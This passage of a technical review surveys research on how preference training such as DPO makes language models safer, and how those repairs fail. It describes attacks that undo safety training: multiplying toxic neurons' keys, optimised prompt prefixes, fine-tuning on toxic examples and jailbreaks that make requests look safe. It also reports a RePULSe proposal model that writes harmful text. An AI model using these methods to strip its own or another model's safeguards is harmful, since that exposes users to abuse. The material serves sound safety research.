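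This mechanism differs from squeezing, although the two often occur together. When the preferred and rejected tokens are alternatives at the same position, the $p_i$ terms in the two halves of the DPO loss cancel. If each logit could move independently, the preferred token would then always gain probability. Squeezing occurs in longer answers, after the two texts have diverged, and spreads because the model uses the same weights at every position.

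In the experiment most relevant to safety, Razin and colleagues trained Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 85% of the unsafe prompts in SORRY-Bench, a refusal benchmark. They sampled two answers to each prompt from each model, had a judge label refusals, and ran DPO with refusals as the preferred answers. Although nothing in the data rewarded helpfulness, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama, with similar drops on the remaining prompts. Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of pairs contained two refusals. In those pairs, a reward model had picked the better refusal, and DPO lowered the probability of the other in order to favour it.

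Razin and colleagues derive a score that predicts which pairs will do this. If $H^+$ is the sum of the hidden vectors that the model computes over the preferred answer, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one, the score is

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H^+, H^- \rangle - \|H^+\|^2.$$

A high score means the model represents the two answers similarly. With 512-pair subsets of a general preference dataset, training on higher-scoring subsets lowered the preferred answers' log-probability more, and training on the lowest-scoring subsets raised it. The number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, a measure suggested earlier, did not predict the falls. In the refusal experiment, keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised the refusal rate. Adding an SFT term on the preferred answer also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less. For someone repairing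 a model, the practical lesson is to pair a refusal with a harmful answer and to discard pairs of two refusals or two harmful answers. Refusal rates fell when Razin and colleagues trained on either kind alone.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) traces the squeezing effect to negative updates that grow fastest along sharply curved directions of the loss, and proposes an optimiser to counter this. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO with other divergences and derives a condition they must meet to prevent displacement.

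### Toxic vectors that survive DPO

DPO works better on pairs of toxic and harmless continuations than on pairs of refusals, as expected, because the continuations differ more. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied GPT-2 Medium, an old model with 355 million parameters. They built 24,576 pairs of continuations, using sentences from Wikipedia as prompts. The harmless continuation was the text GPT-2 found most likely, and they produced the toxic one by steering generation with a toxicity classifier. Using the model's most likely text as the preferred continuation probably helped, because any probability that DPO shifted towards the model's top tokens also moved towards the preferred text.

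On 1,199 prompts that tend to provoke extremely toxic text, the model's average toxicity score from Perspective API, an automated detector, fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text rose slightly, from 21.7 to 23.3. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability per token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

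GPT-2 Medium keeps a running vector of 1,024 numbers for each token, and each of its 24 layers adds something to this vector. Part of every layer is a block called an MLP, which contains 4,096 neurons. Neuron $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$, and the block adds

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = \sigma(k_i \cdot x),$$

where $x$ is the running vector and $\sigma$ is here an activation function that maps most negative inputs to values near zero. The number $m_i$ is the neuron's activation. When $x$ points in the direction of $k_i$, the activation is large, and the block adds a lot of $v_i$, which makes some next tokens likelier and others less likely.

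Lee and colleagues trained a probe to recognise toxic comments and looked for value vectors that pointed in the same direction as the probe. One in layer 19 promotes swear words, and another in layer 12 promotes words such as "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting the layer-19 vector from the running vector in the last layer cut the toxicity score to 0.305 without any training.

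DPO left these toxic vectors almost unchanged. Every weight matrix and vector had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original, where 1 means an identical direction. But the toxic vectors' activations dropped, because many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift of the running vector away from the regions where toxic neurons fire.

Most neurons are inactive on any given prompt, but GPT-2's activation function gives inactive neurons slightly negative activations. DPO nudged their value vectors in the opposite direction to this shift, and the negative activations reversed the sign, which produced the shift. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains why the changes are so small and widely spread.

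If DPO leaves the toxic vectors in place and only keeps the model from activating them, it should be easy to undo. Lee and colleagues multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which made the neurons activate more readily. The toxicity score rose back to 0.458, just above the original model's score, and perplexity stayed at 23.3. Anyone with the weights can make this edit in a few lines of code.

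### Half the neurons move the wrong way

The experiment with seven neurons shows that toxic neurons can bring the toxicity back, but not that DPO removed it by reducing their activation. Neurons with keys scaled up tenfold might produce toxic text even if DPO had worked in some other way. Yang and colleagues tested directly whether reduced activation explains DPO's effect, using GPT-2 Medium and three newer models, apparently with the same 24,576 pairs. They scored toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier that outputs a likelihood between 0 and 1. They also reported the logarithm of perplexity, and the table shows those values converted back to perplexity.

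| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Perplexity before DPO | Perplexity after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 21.8 | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 100 | 172 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 5.8 | 7.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 7.0 | 14.7 |

Toxicity fell by between 50% and 62%. Llama's perplexity on ordinary encyclopedia text doubled, with log perplexity rising from 1.94 to 2.69. Word overlap between the model's continuations and the real ones, a cruder measure of quality, barely changed. If the training pairs are those of Lee and colleagues, the preferred texts came from GPT-2, so the newer models learned to favour the prose of a much weaker model. That could explain the rise in perplexity. GPT-2's own perplexity rose the least, by 7%, which fits this explanation, although the models differ in many other ways.

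Yang and colleagues used activation patching to measure how much the toxic neurons contribute to DPO's effect. They took the 256 neurons whose value vectors were closest to the toxicity probe and, in the original model, fixed each one's activation at its average value after DPO. If DPO works by quieting these neurons, the patched model should be about as low in toxicity as the DPO-trained one. In Llama, patching lowered toxicity from 0.496 to 0.488, while DPO lowered it to 0.241, so the toxic neurons account for about 3% of the reduction. The share was 2.5% in Gemma, 16.5% in Mistral and 24% in GPT-2. Fixing activations at their average may understate the role of neurons that fire rarely but strongly, but that error would have to be very large for the earlier explanation to hold, at least in Llama and Gemma.

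The rest of the effect comes from small shifts in neurons throughout the model. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by how far its value vector points in the toxic direction. DPO lowered this contribution in 52% to 58% of neurons and raised it in the others. The total decrease and total increase are both large and nearly cancel, leaving a net reduction in toxicity.

Yang and colleagues sort the neurons whose contribution fell into four groups, according to whether the value vector points towards or away from toxicity and whether the activation was positive or negative before DPO:

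- Toxic direction, positive activation: the activation falls, so the neuron adds less toxicity. These are the neurons that Lee and colleagues described.
- Toxic direction, negative activation: the activation becomes more negative, so the neuron subtracts more toxicity.
- Anti-toxic direction, positive activation: the activation rises, and the neuron pushes harder against toxicity.
- Anti-toxic direction, negative activation: the activation moves up towards zero, so the neuron stops adding toxicity by the back door. With an alignment of −0.5, for instance, a change in activation from −0.10 to −0.04 cuts the contribution from 0.05 to 0.02.

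In Llama, each group makes up about a quarter of the 239,460 neurons involved. In GPT-2, 90% of the neurons involved had negative activations. Patching all four groups brought toxicity to 0.139 in GPT-2 and 0.138 in Mistral, well below the levels in the DPO-trained models. In Gemma and Llama, it brought toxicity to 0.260 and 0.278, slightly above the DPO levels.

The four groups cover every possible combination of signs, so together they contain all the neurons that moved in the helpful direction. Copying only the helpful changes ought to help, so this result is not very surprising. It is more informative that any small subset achieves so little. In Llama, patching every neuron in the first group lowered toxicity only to 0.488.

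Yang and colleagues also imitated DPO without training. They adjusted 55% of neurons by 1% each, down or up depending on whether the neuron raises or lowers toxicity. Llama's toxicity fell to 0.241, the same as with DPO, and its log perplexity rose only from 1.94 to 1.96. But word overlap fell more than under DPO, from 0.225 to 0.196.

All this depends on using a single toxic direction per model. When Yang and colleagues used three directions for GPT-2, many neurons counted as toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, so the neurons no longer fell into clear groups.

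### Inputs that look safe

The toxicity studies use prompts that provoke abuse to compare models before and after training, so they provide little evidence about how a repaired model treats other prompts. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied this in models that learn to refuse. They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines a task with an object, as "design" can be combined with "cycle" or "bomb". Safety training then taught the models to output a special empty token for unsafe combinations and to perform the task for the rest. The researchers compared SFT, DPO and an unlearning method that adds gradient ascent on the bad answers.

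Let $W$ be a weight matrix before safety training and $\Delta W$ the change that the training makes. In all three methods the change was small and had a particular structure, which a two-dimensional example can show. Take

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For an input $(a, b)$, the original matrix $W$ outputs $(a, 0)$, so the second coordinate of its output is always 0. This unused direction is the null space of $W^\top$, the transpose of $W$. The change $\Delta W$ adds $b$ in that direction only, so the new matrix outputs $(a, b)$. Suppose $b$ measures how unsafe the input looks. A harmless request with $b = 0$ gives the same output as before, but a request with $b = 3$ gives $(a, 3)$ instead of $(a, 0)$, and later layers can use the second coordinate to trigger a refusal.

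The trained models approximated this pattern. $\Delta W$ wrote mostly to directions that $W$ hardly used, and it affected unsafe inputs strongly but safe ones barely at all. As a result, the activations of safe and unsafe inputs formed separate clusters, which were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after SFT.

On this account, a jailbreak succeeds when it makes $b$ small, so that the model handles the request much as it would have before the safety training. Jain and colleagues found that successful attacks on their models produced activations close to those of safe inputs, and that $\Delta W$ barely affected these activations. Against a DPO-trained model, the success rate ranged from 31.5% for the weakest jailbreak to 97.2% for the strongest. They could also strengthen a weak repair by scaling $\Delta W$ by a factor greater than one, which made the SFT model more resistant to jailbreaks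 and preserved its performance on safe inputs.

They found similar clusters in Llama-2 and Llama-3 by comparing the base models with Meta's chat versions. This comparison is less controlled because the chat versions had also been trained to follow instructions, so $\Delta W$ also includes the changes from that training.

All three groups agree that preference training changes the weights very little and leaves the unwanted ability in place, but they disagree about how targeted the change is. Jain and colleagues describe a few directions that matter mainly for unsafe inputs, while Yang and colleagues describe a shift across all neurons, half of it counterproductive. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a single direction in a layer's output can be the sum of small contributions from thousands of neurons, and Lee and colleagues did see a consistent shift in one direction.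 The tasks also differ, since a refusal depends on recognising a bad request, whereas a model that continues text has to avoid abuse at every word.

The evidence still conflicts on whether DPO acts only on text that looks unsafe. Llama's perplexity on Wikipedia doubled after DPO, so in that experiment at least, the training also affected a lot of harmless text.

### Teaching the model why to refuse

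If refusals depend on whether a request looks unsafe, one response is to make the model reason about what the request means. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, first tested whether existing refusals involve such reasoning. In Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, they found the attention heads (components that move information between tokens) whose activations best predicted whether an answer to a reasoning problem was right. They then disabled the top 10% of these heads in the first 11 layers. The accuracy of probes for correct reasoning dropped to chance, while that of probes separating safe from unsafe answers stayed close to 100%. The researchers conclude that refusals rely on surface patterns. The evidence is suggestive, but an easy distinction would survive this damage better than a hard one, whether or not it relied on reasoning.

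They then trained models to write out their reasoning before the final answer. In about 15% of the remaining failures, sound reasoning led to a harmful answer or bad reasoning led to a safe one. Ordinary DPO treats the whole output as one unit, so it doesn't correct the faulty part separately. Alignment-Weighted DPO (AW-DPO) uses a judge model to score the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer, computes a separate DPO loss for each, and weights each loss in proportion to the difference in harm scores between the preferred and rejected outputs. If the scores differ by 1 for the reasoning and by 3 for the answer, the weights are 0.25 and 0.75.

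Hu and colleagues attacked the models with 20 kinds of jailbreak and measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam:

| Model | Attack success, DPO | Attack success, AW-DPO | MMLU, DPO | MMLU, AW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 9.1% | 3.4% | 41.5% | 45.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0% | 0.6% | 50.6% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0% | 0.8% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 3.8% | 0.9% | 41.5% | 54.7% |

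The large difference in Mistral's MMLU score may be unreliable. Hu and colleagues report exactly the same average and spread for Llama-2-7B under DPO, so one of the two entries may be a copying error. The DPO models in this table also started from ordinary safety SFT without written reasoning, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the weighted loss. On Llama-3.1-8B, AW-DPO also did better than DPO when both used the same data. MMLU doesn't measure the kind of over-refusal that affected Phi-3.

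Hu and colleagues also added text to the prompt to make the model skip its reasoning, and the model stayed about as safe. That is good news for anyone deploying the model, but it complicates the explanation because it suggests that the refusals don't depend on the written reasoning either.

### Erasing the difference between toxic and harmless text

Lee and colleagues asked whether training could remove the toxic regions instead of steering around them. Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) try to do this in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* with a method called REPO, which uses the same kind of pairs as DPO but trains on the model's internal activations.

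A small extra network, the discriminator, reads the activations at each token in the last layer and guesses whether the token comes from a toxic or a harmless continuation. The discriminator trains to guess correctly, and the language model trains to make it fail. If the activations for toxic text become the same as those for harmless text, the next-token probabilities must become the same too, because the model computes them from those activations. A KL penalty at every token of the harmless text keeps the model close to the original there. The language model minimises

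$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} - (1-\alpha)\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the KL penalty, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{disc}}$ is the discriminator's error and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

On GPT-2 Small, REPO cut toxicity from 0.512 to 0.191, while perplexity barely changed, from 28.0 to 28.2. REPO changed the weights more than DPO did, but the effects were concentrated on toxic words and in the later layers. Under both methods, activations changed most in the neurons that point most strongly towards or away from toxicity, which supports Yang and colleagues' point that the anti-toxic neurons matter too. REPO changed the most strongly toxic neurons much more than DPO did.

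Sepahvand and colleagues then tried to bring the toxicity back in four ways. They fine-tuned the repaired models on 1,000 harmless examples or on 10 toxic ones. They searched for prompt prefixes that push the repaired model's activations towards those of the original. They also computed the average difference between the two models' activations and removed that direction from the repaired model's activations as it ran. The last two attacks also need the original model's weights.

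| Average toxicity score | GPT-2 Medium, DPO | GPT-2 Medium, REPO | Gemma-2B, DPO | Gemma-2B, REPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.486 | 0.486 |
| After the repair | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.244 | 0.215 |
| Fine-tuned on harmless text | 0.237 | 0.207 | 0.304 | 0.216 |
| Fine-tuned on toxic text | 0.357 | 0.294 | 0.304 | 0.257 |
| Optimised prefixes | 0.660 | 0.208 | 0.269 | 0.217 |
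| Difference removed | 0.315 | 0.308 | 0.248 | 0.217 |

Before any attack, REPO is only slightly better than DPO. The optimised prefixes show the biggest difference. They made the DPO-trained GPT-2 more toxic than the original model and had almost no effect on the REPO version. (The two fine-tuning results for Gemma under DPO are identical, which may be another copying error.)

The other attacks on GPT-2 suggest that REPO falls short of the erasure in its name. Ten toxic examples restored 29% of the toxicity that REPO had removed, compared with 46% for DPO. Removing the average difference in activations left the two repaired versions about equally toxic. Gemma-2B was more resistant, but it is the largest model in the study, and these results do not show whether the advantage would carry over to models of the size people use as assistants.

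## RePULSe: training on unsafe outputs too rare to be sampled

The toxicity studies used prompts chosen to provoke abuse, so the models produced it often. A well-trained assistant gives unsafe answers much more rarely, and someone repairing it may never see the ones that matter. Zhao and colleagues developed RePULSe, short for "Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Low-reward Sequences", to train on these rare answers.

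### The arithmetic of rare failures

An output with a probability of one in a million has about a 10% chance of appearing at least once in 100,000 training samples. In a billion user queries, it would appear about 1,000 times.

Ordinary RL directly penalises only the bad outputs that the model samples, so it has fewer of them to penalise as the model improves. An output with a probability of 1% appears about 1,000 times in 100,000 samples, but only about ten times once its probability has fallen to 0.01%. Training on other answers can still make bad ones rarer indirectly.

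Rare failures are widespread even in safety-trained models. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five open-weight models 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak. They compared one greedy answer to each request, generated by always picking the most likely token, with 10,000 random samples. A judge model scored the answers.

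| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

False alarms inflate the last column. With 10,000 samples per request, a judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 10,000 would mistakenly include 63% of requests in that column. The Olmo result suggests that this judge makes fewer false alarms. Even if every flagged Olmo answer were a false alarm, the rate would be only about 2 in 100,000, assuming it is the same for all requests. False alarms alone could explain Llama-3.1-8B's 74.0% only if the rate were about seven times higher on that model's refusals.

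### A second model that proposes bad answers

RePULSe trains the model under repair, $p_\theta$, alongside a second model called the proposal, $q_\xi$. The proposal can start as a copy of $p_\theta$, but it learns to produce the low-reward answers that $p_\theta$ now rarely produces.

Zhao and colleagues first define the distribution that the proposal should imitate. They call it the target distribution:

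$$\sigma_\theta(y \mid x) \propto p_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}.$$

The formula resembles the optimal solution to RL with a KL penalty, but the minus sign makes it favour answers with a low reward $r$, and $\beta$ sets how strongly. Because the formula also contains $p_\theta$, it gives more weight, among equally bad answers, to those the model is more likely to give. The target changes as $p_\theta$ changes, so training keeps shifting to the bad answers that are currently most likely. In limited tests, a target based on the original model worked worse.

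Suppose the model now answers the question about the barking dog with "Tell its owner" 99.99% of the time. "Poison it" has a probability of 8 in 100,000 and "Feed it rat bait" 2 in 100,000. The good answer has a reward of 2, each bad answer has a reward of −4, and $\beta$ is 2.

| Answer | Model $p_\theta$ | Reward | Target $\sigma_\theta$ | Proposal $q_\xi$ | Importance weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
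| Tell its owner | 0.99990 | 2 | 0.058 | 0.30 | 0.061 |
| Poison it | 0.00008 | −4 | 0.754 | 0.60 | 0.397 |
| Feed it rat bait | 0.00002 | −4 | 0.188 | 0.10 | 0.596 |

Together, the two bad answers make up 0.01% of the model's output but 94% of the target. Their ratio stays four to one because their rewards are equal.

With three possible answers, anyone could sample from the target directly. Real answers are too numerous for that, so RePULSe samples from the proposal and corrects for the difference with importance weights:

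$$w(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}}{q_\xi(y \mid x)}.$$

An answer that the proposal gives too rarely, compared with the target, gets a larger weight. Suppose ten samples from the proposal contain "Tell its owner" three times, "Poison it" six times and "Feed it rat bait" once. The weights add up to 3 × 0.061 + 6 × 0.397 + 0.596 = 3.16. Dividing each answer's combined weight by this total gives shares of 5.8%, 75.4% and 18.8%. These equal the target probabilities because the samples match the proposal's probabilities exactly. The larger experiments used only four or five samples per prompt, so their estimates were much noisier.

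### Why the proposal should cover many kinds of failure

Importance weights can't correct for an answer that the proposal never produces. If the proposal learned to write only "Poison it", training would suppress that answer but not the one about rat bait.

Zhao and colleagues train the proposal to minimise the KL divergence $D_{\text{KL}}(\sigma_\theta \| q_\xi)$, which they call mass-covering, rather than $D_{\text{KL}}(q_\xi \| \sigma_\theta)$. For a proposal that always says "Poison it", the first divergence is infinite, because the target contains other answers to which the proposal gives no probability. The second is only 0.28, because "Poison it" is also common in the target.

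The simplest way to do this is to raise the proposal's log-probability on its own samples in proportion to their weights. But if all the samples for a prompt happen to be identical, their weights are equal, so training makes that answer even more likely and the proposal can get stuck on it. RePULSe uses a version of contrastive twist learning, which subtracts a second term that averages to zero over many samples but cancels the update when all samples are the same.

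### One training step

1. For each prompt, sample several answers from the proposal, score them with the reward model and compute their importance weights.
2. Use these answers and weights to update the proposal.
3. Sample several answers from the model under repair and score them too.
4. Update the model under repair with both sets of answers.

The last update combines ordinary RL with gradient ascent on bad outputs:

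$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \lambda \Big( \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\big[(r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] - \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \sigma_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\big] \Big).$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the second term, the gradient ascent. At $\alpha = 0$ only ordinary RL remains. Zhao and colleagues found that values between 0.1 and 0.2 usually worked best, since higher values damaged the average answer too much.

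In the dog example, the RL term pushes "Poison it" down with an average strength of 0.00008 × 6 = 0.00048, where 6 is the gap between its reward and the average. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the second term adds a push of 0.1 × 0.754 = 0.075, about 157 times as strong. If both bad answers become ten times rarer, the RL term's push also shrinks to a tenth, but the second term's push falls by only a third, to 0.050.

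By then, however, "Tell its owner" makes up 38% of the target, so the second term also pushes down a good answer. Raising $\beta$ from 2 to 3 would cut this share to below 0.2%. Applying gradient ascent to very unlikely text is also risky, because the squeezing effect is strongest there. The RL term helps with both problems by rewarding good answers in the same update.

Zhao and colleagues tried RL instead of gradient ascent on the proposal's samples, but it worked poorly. Nearly all of these samples are bad, and RL raises the probability of those that score above their average. The model therefore learned to give bad answers, though not the worst ones.

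### Two-token answers with exact probabilities

The first experiment was small enough to compute the total probability of bad outputs exactly. DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2, completed the prompt "This man is a" with at most two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward. An output counted as bad if it contained a token from a short list, $B$, made up mostly of swear words. Its total probability is

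$$\sum_{y_1 \in B} p(y_1) + \sum_{y_1 \notin B} p(y_1) \sum_{y_2 \in B} p(y_2 \mid y_1).$$

The first sum takes a single run of the model. The second takes about 50,000 runs, one for each acceptable first token.

Two standard RL algorithms, PPO and RLOO, lowered this probability quickly at first and then barely at all. RePULSe kept lowering it throughout training and reached a much lower level, with almost the same average reward. The word list was not used in training, so it served as a second detector, and the gain can't come only from answers that exploit the classifier's errors.

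The trained model's text was poor. Near the end of training, typical outputs included "member member" and "contributor contributor", which Zhao and colleagues attribute to a quirk of the toxicity classifier and the lack of a KL penalty. The proposal had meanwhile learned to follow the same first words with a vulgar one.

### SmolLM and Llama

Zhao and colleagues then trained two chat models on 20,000 prompts, a mix of harmful and ordinary requests, and tested the models on held-out prompts from the same sources.

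| | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | Deberta-v3-large-v2 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-1B |
| Maximum answer length | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Usual range of rewards | −7 to 7 | −10 to 10 |
| A bad output scores below | −5 | −7 |
| KL penalty coefficient | 0.2 | 2 |
| Training runs with different random seeds | 10 | 5 |
| Held-out answers per run | 10,000 prompts × 5 | 2,500 prompts × 4 |

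They set the thresholds after reading samples, choosing values low enough that most answers below them were clearly terrible. Higher thresholds would have caught more unsafe answers, but also a lot of nonsense.

The paper compares RePULSe with four baselines: PPO, RLOO, RLOO with a modified reward that penalised bad answers exponentially more, and a method that used RePULSe's loss but drew the bad answers from the model under repair instead of a separate proposal model. RePULSe samples from two models at each step, which roughly doubles the computation. To keep the comparison fair, every method got the same total number of samples, so the baselines made four passes through the prompts and RePULSe made two, with half as many updates to the model under repair.

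The main measure was the trade-off between bad outputs and average return, which is the reward minus the KL penalty. The KL penalty makes some trade-off unavoidable. If the original model gave bad outputs any probability, the policy with the highest return still gives them a little, so any policy with fewer bad outputs must have a lower return. One method can still improve on another by producing fewer bad outputs at the same return.

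RePULSe did so in both experiments. With SmolLM, the improvement appeared among the settings with the lowest rates of bad outputs. RePULSe's lead was larger when every method made two passes. In a test with automatically optimised adversarial suffixes on ten held-out prompts, attacks appeared to succeed less often against RePULSe than against the baselines.

These failures were rare, but far more common than one in a million. Zhao and colleagues also report the average return of the worst 0.01% of answers from SmolLM and the worst 0.3% from Llama. They chose these percentages to give rewards similar to those below the thresholds, so the rates of bad outputs were probably of the same order. At 0.01%, one SmolLM run of 50,000 answers would contain about five bad ones. That is too few to distinguish a halved rate from chance, so the averages over ten runs are important.

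### Limits of the method

The larger experiments used the same reward model for training and judging, so part of the improvement could come from answers that the reward model scores too highly. SmolLM's answers show that a model can score well without clearly refusing. When asked how to steal a friend's car, the trained model gave no instructions, but it began "What a fascinating question!" and added that it had no personal experiences or emotions. The answer ended at 20 tokens, so the test would miss an unsafe passage later in a long answer.

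The reward models also give low scores to unhelpful answers. On ordinary prompts, such as one about the health benefits of drinking water, the proposals tended to produce nonsense. As a result, some of RePULSe's training targets bad answers that aren't dangerous.

Halving the number of updates matters more when the model is still improving quickly. The relatively high KL penalties let the model come close to its final level within the available time. With lower penalties, RePULSe could beat baselines that also made two passes, but it was far behind baselines that made four. Zhao and colleagues expect it to catch up with enough training, but they could not test this at that scale.

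The proposal may also have little to learn from, because early samples contain few bad answers if the original model is already quite safe. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) tested this step separately. It sampled a billion responses from the open-weight model Qwen3.5-0.8B and labelled them for simple behaviours such as swearing or switching to Chinese. It used 21 prompt-behaviour pairs, with probabilities from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, to compare methods for building a model that produces the behaviour in a realistic way.

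Contrastive twist learning did no better than plain SFT on examples found by brute-force sampling. SFT needed about a million model runs to match methods that use little compute, such as writing a system prompt, and more to beat them. The other training methods mostly failed on the rarest behaviours because they found so few examples.

These results don't transfer directly to RePULSe. The methods in *PosteriorBench* received only a yes-or-no label, whereas a reward model's scores can show which of two harmless answers is closer to being harmful. RePULSe also trains a complete language model as its proposal, while the benchmark's version of contrastive twist learning trains a small network on top of a frozen one. But Xun and colleagues point out that many failures of interest come with only a yes-or-no label. For those, the proposal would probably need many samples before it became useful.

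*TAP* (2026) describes a simpler method for training agents, which does not use a proposal. It gives the model's own samples exponentially more weight the lower their reward. In a group of four with rewards of 1, 1, 1 and −1, the bad sample can get 71% of the weight instead of 25%. But if all four are good, there is no bad sample to give more weight to, so this does not solve the problem of outputs that the model almost never samples.

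The proposal is itself a harmful model. In the experiments it wrote insults to use on a disabled veteran and steps for stealing a car. Zhao and colleagues warn that a capable proposal could do serious damage if someone released, stole or leaked it. They add that anyone could build something similar by running ordinary RL with the reward reversed. A group that publishes its repaired model can take the precaution of keeping the proposal private or deleting it.

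### Bounding a rate after seeing no failures

Suppose a repaired model gives 50,000 answers and the detector flags none. If the true failure rate is $f$ and the samples are independent, the probability of this result is $(1-f)^{50{,}000}$. It drops to 5% when

$$f = 1 - 0.05^{1/50{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{50{,}000},$$

so the tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 6 in 100,000. The same calculation with $n$ samples gives about $3/n$. Showing that a rate is below one in a million takes about three million samples without a single failure.

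SmolLM's 50,000 held-out answers may not be independent, because they came from 10,000 prompts with five answers each. If a few prompts caused all the failures, the tester would learn little more from five answers to the same prompt than from one. In the worst case, the effective sample size is 10,000 and the bound rises to 3 in 10,000.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies a standard two-sided interval, which gives a slightly looser upper bound of 7.4 in 100,000 for the same data. The paper also computes lower bounds for a single prompt. Its method searches the tree of possible answers, favouring branches that look likely to turn harmful, and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. In the dog example, finding both bad answers would prove that the failure rate is at least 8 + 2 = 10 in 100,000. Branches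 that the search misses can only raise the total. The proof assumes that the classifier is right and that an answer, once harmful, stays harmful whatever follows.

### Estimating a rate with an unsafe model

Importance weights can also measure a rare failure. A tester samples answers $y_1, \dots, y_n$ from a model $q$ that misbehaves often, then corrects for how much more often it does so than the model under test:

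$$\hat f = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{q(y_i \mid x)}\, h(y_i),$$

where $h$ is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. With the same ten samples as before, "Poison it" contributes 0.00008/0.60 six times, and "Feed it rat bait" contributes 0.00002/0.10 once. The sum is 0.001, and dividing by ten gives the correct rate of 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling would need about 10,000 answers to find one failure.

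Angell and colleagues build the unsafe model by steering, or adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations. They compute the vector from the average difference between activations on safe and unsafe examples. To keep the unsafe model close to the original, they can blend the two models' next-token probabilities or switch back to the original model after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

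This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach the same accuracy, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. However, the reference values came from 10,000 ordinary samples per request, which contain only about one failure at that rate. The main comparison also left out requests for which the reference found no failures. Some published estimates are far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion for Phi-4, and the study did not check those.

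The estimates depend on the unsafe model covering all the important kinds of failure. Suppose the unsafe model said "Feed it rat bait" once in 1,000 answers instead of once in ten. Most sets of 100 samples would miss this answer and give an estimate of about 8 in 100,000. About one set in ten would include it and give an estimate of about 28 in 100,000. The average over many sets would still be right, but a tester with only one set would not know whether its estimate was too low or too high.

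Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, address this by training the unsafe model's weights and checking during training that the estimate doesn't depend mostly on a few samples. They tested the method on events whose probabilities were independently known, such as whether particular tokens appear, at rates as low as one in a billion. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small, 95% of estimates for the rarest events were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. That is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of one in a million from one in a billion, but not to confirm that a repair has halved a rate.

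Steering may work less well for other behaviours. In *PosteriorBench*, steered models failed on some behaviours regardless of their rarity, and one example output for a swearing task was mostly gibberish. Outputs like that have little in common with the original model's failures.

### Different wordings, different rates

The rate of harmful answers to one prompt is a poor predictor of the rate for another, even when the second is a rewording of the first. Angell and colleagues had Grok-3 reword 309 of the harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude. For Qwen2.5-7B, the probability for a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes rose from 0.02% to 45% with the most effective rewording.

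They then used the estimates to predict the worst case on new requests. If a fraction $F$ of requests has a harm probability below some level, the chance that at least one of $n$ new requests exceeds it is $1 - F^n$. With $F = 0.999$ and $n = 1{,}000$, this is 63%. Predictions from a random 30% of the rewordings matched the other 70% well, but this was a fairly easy test because both groups contained rewordings of the same requests.

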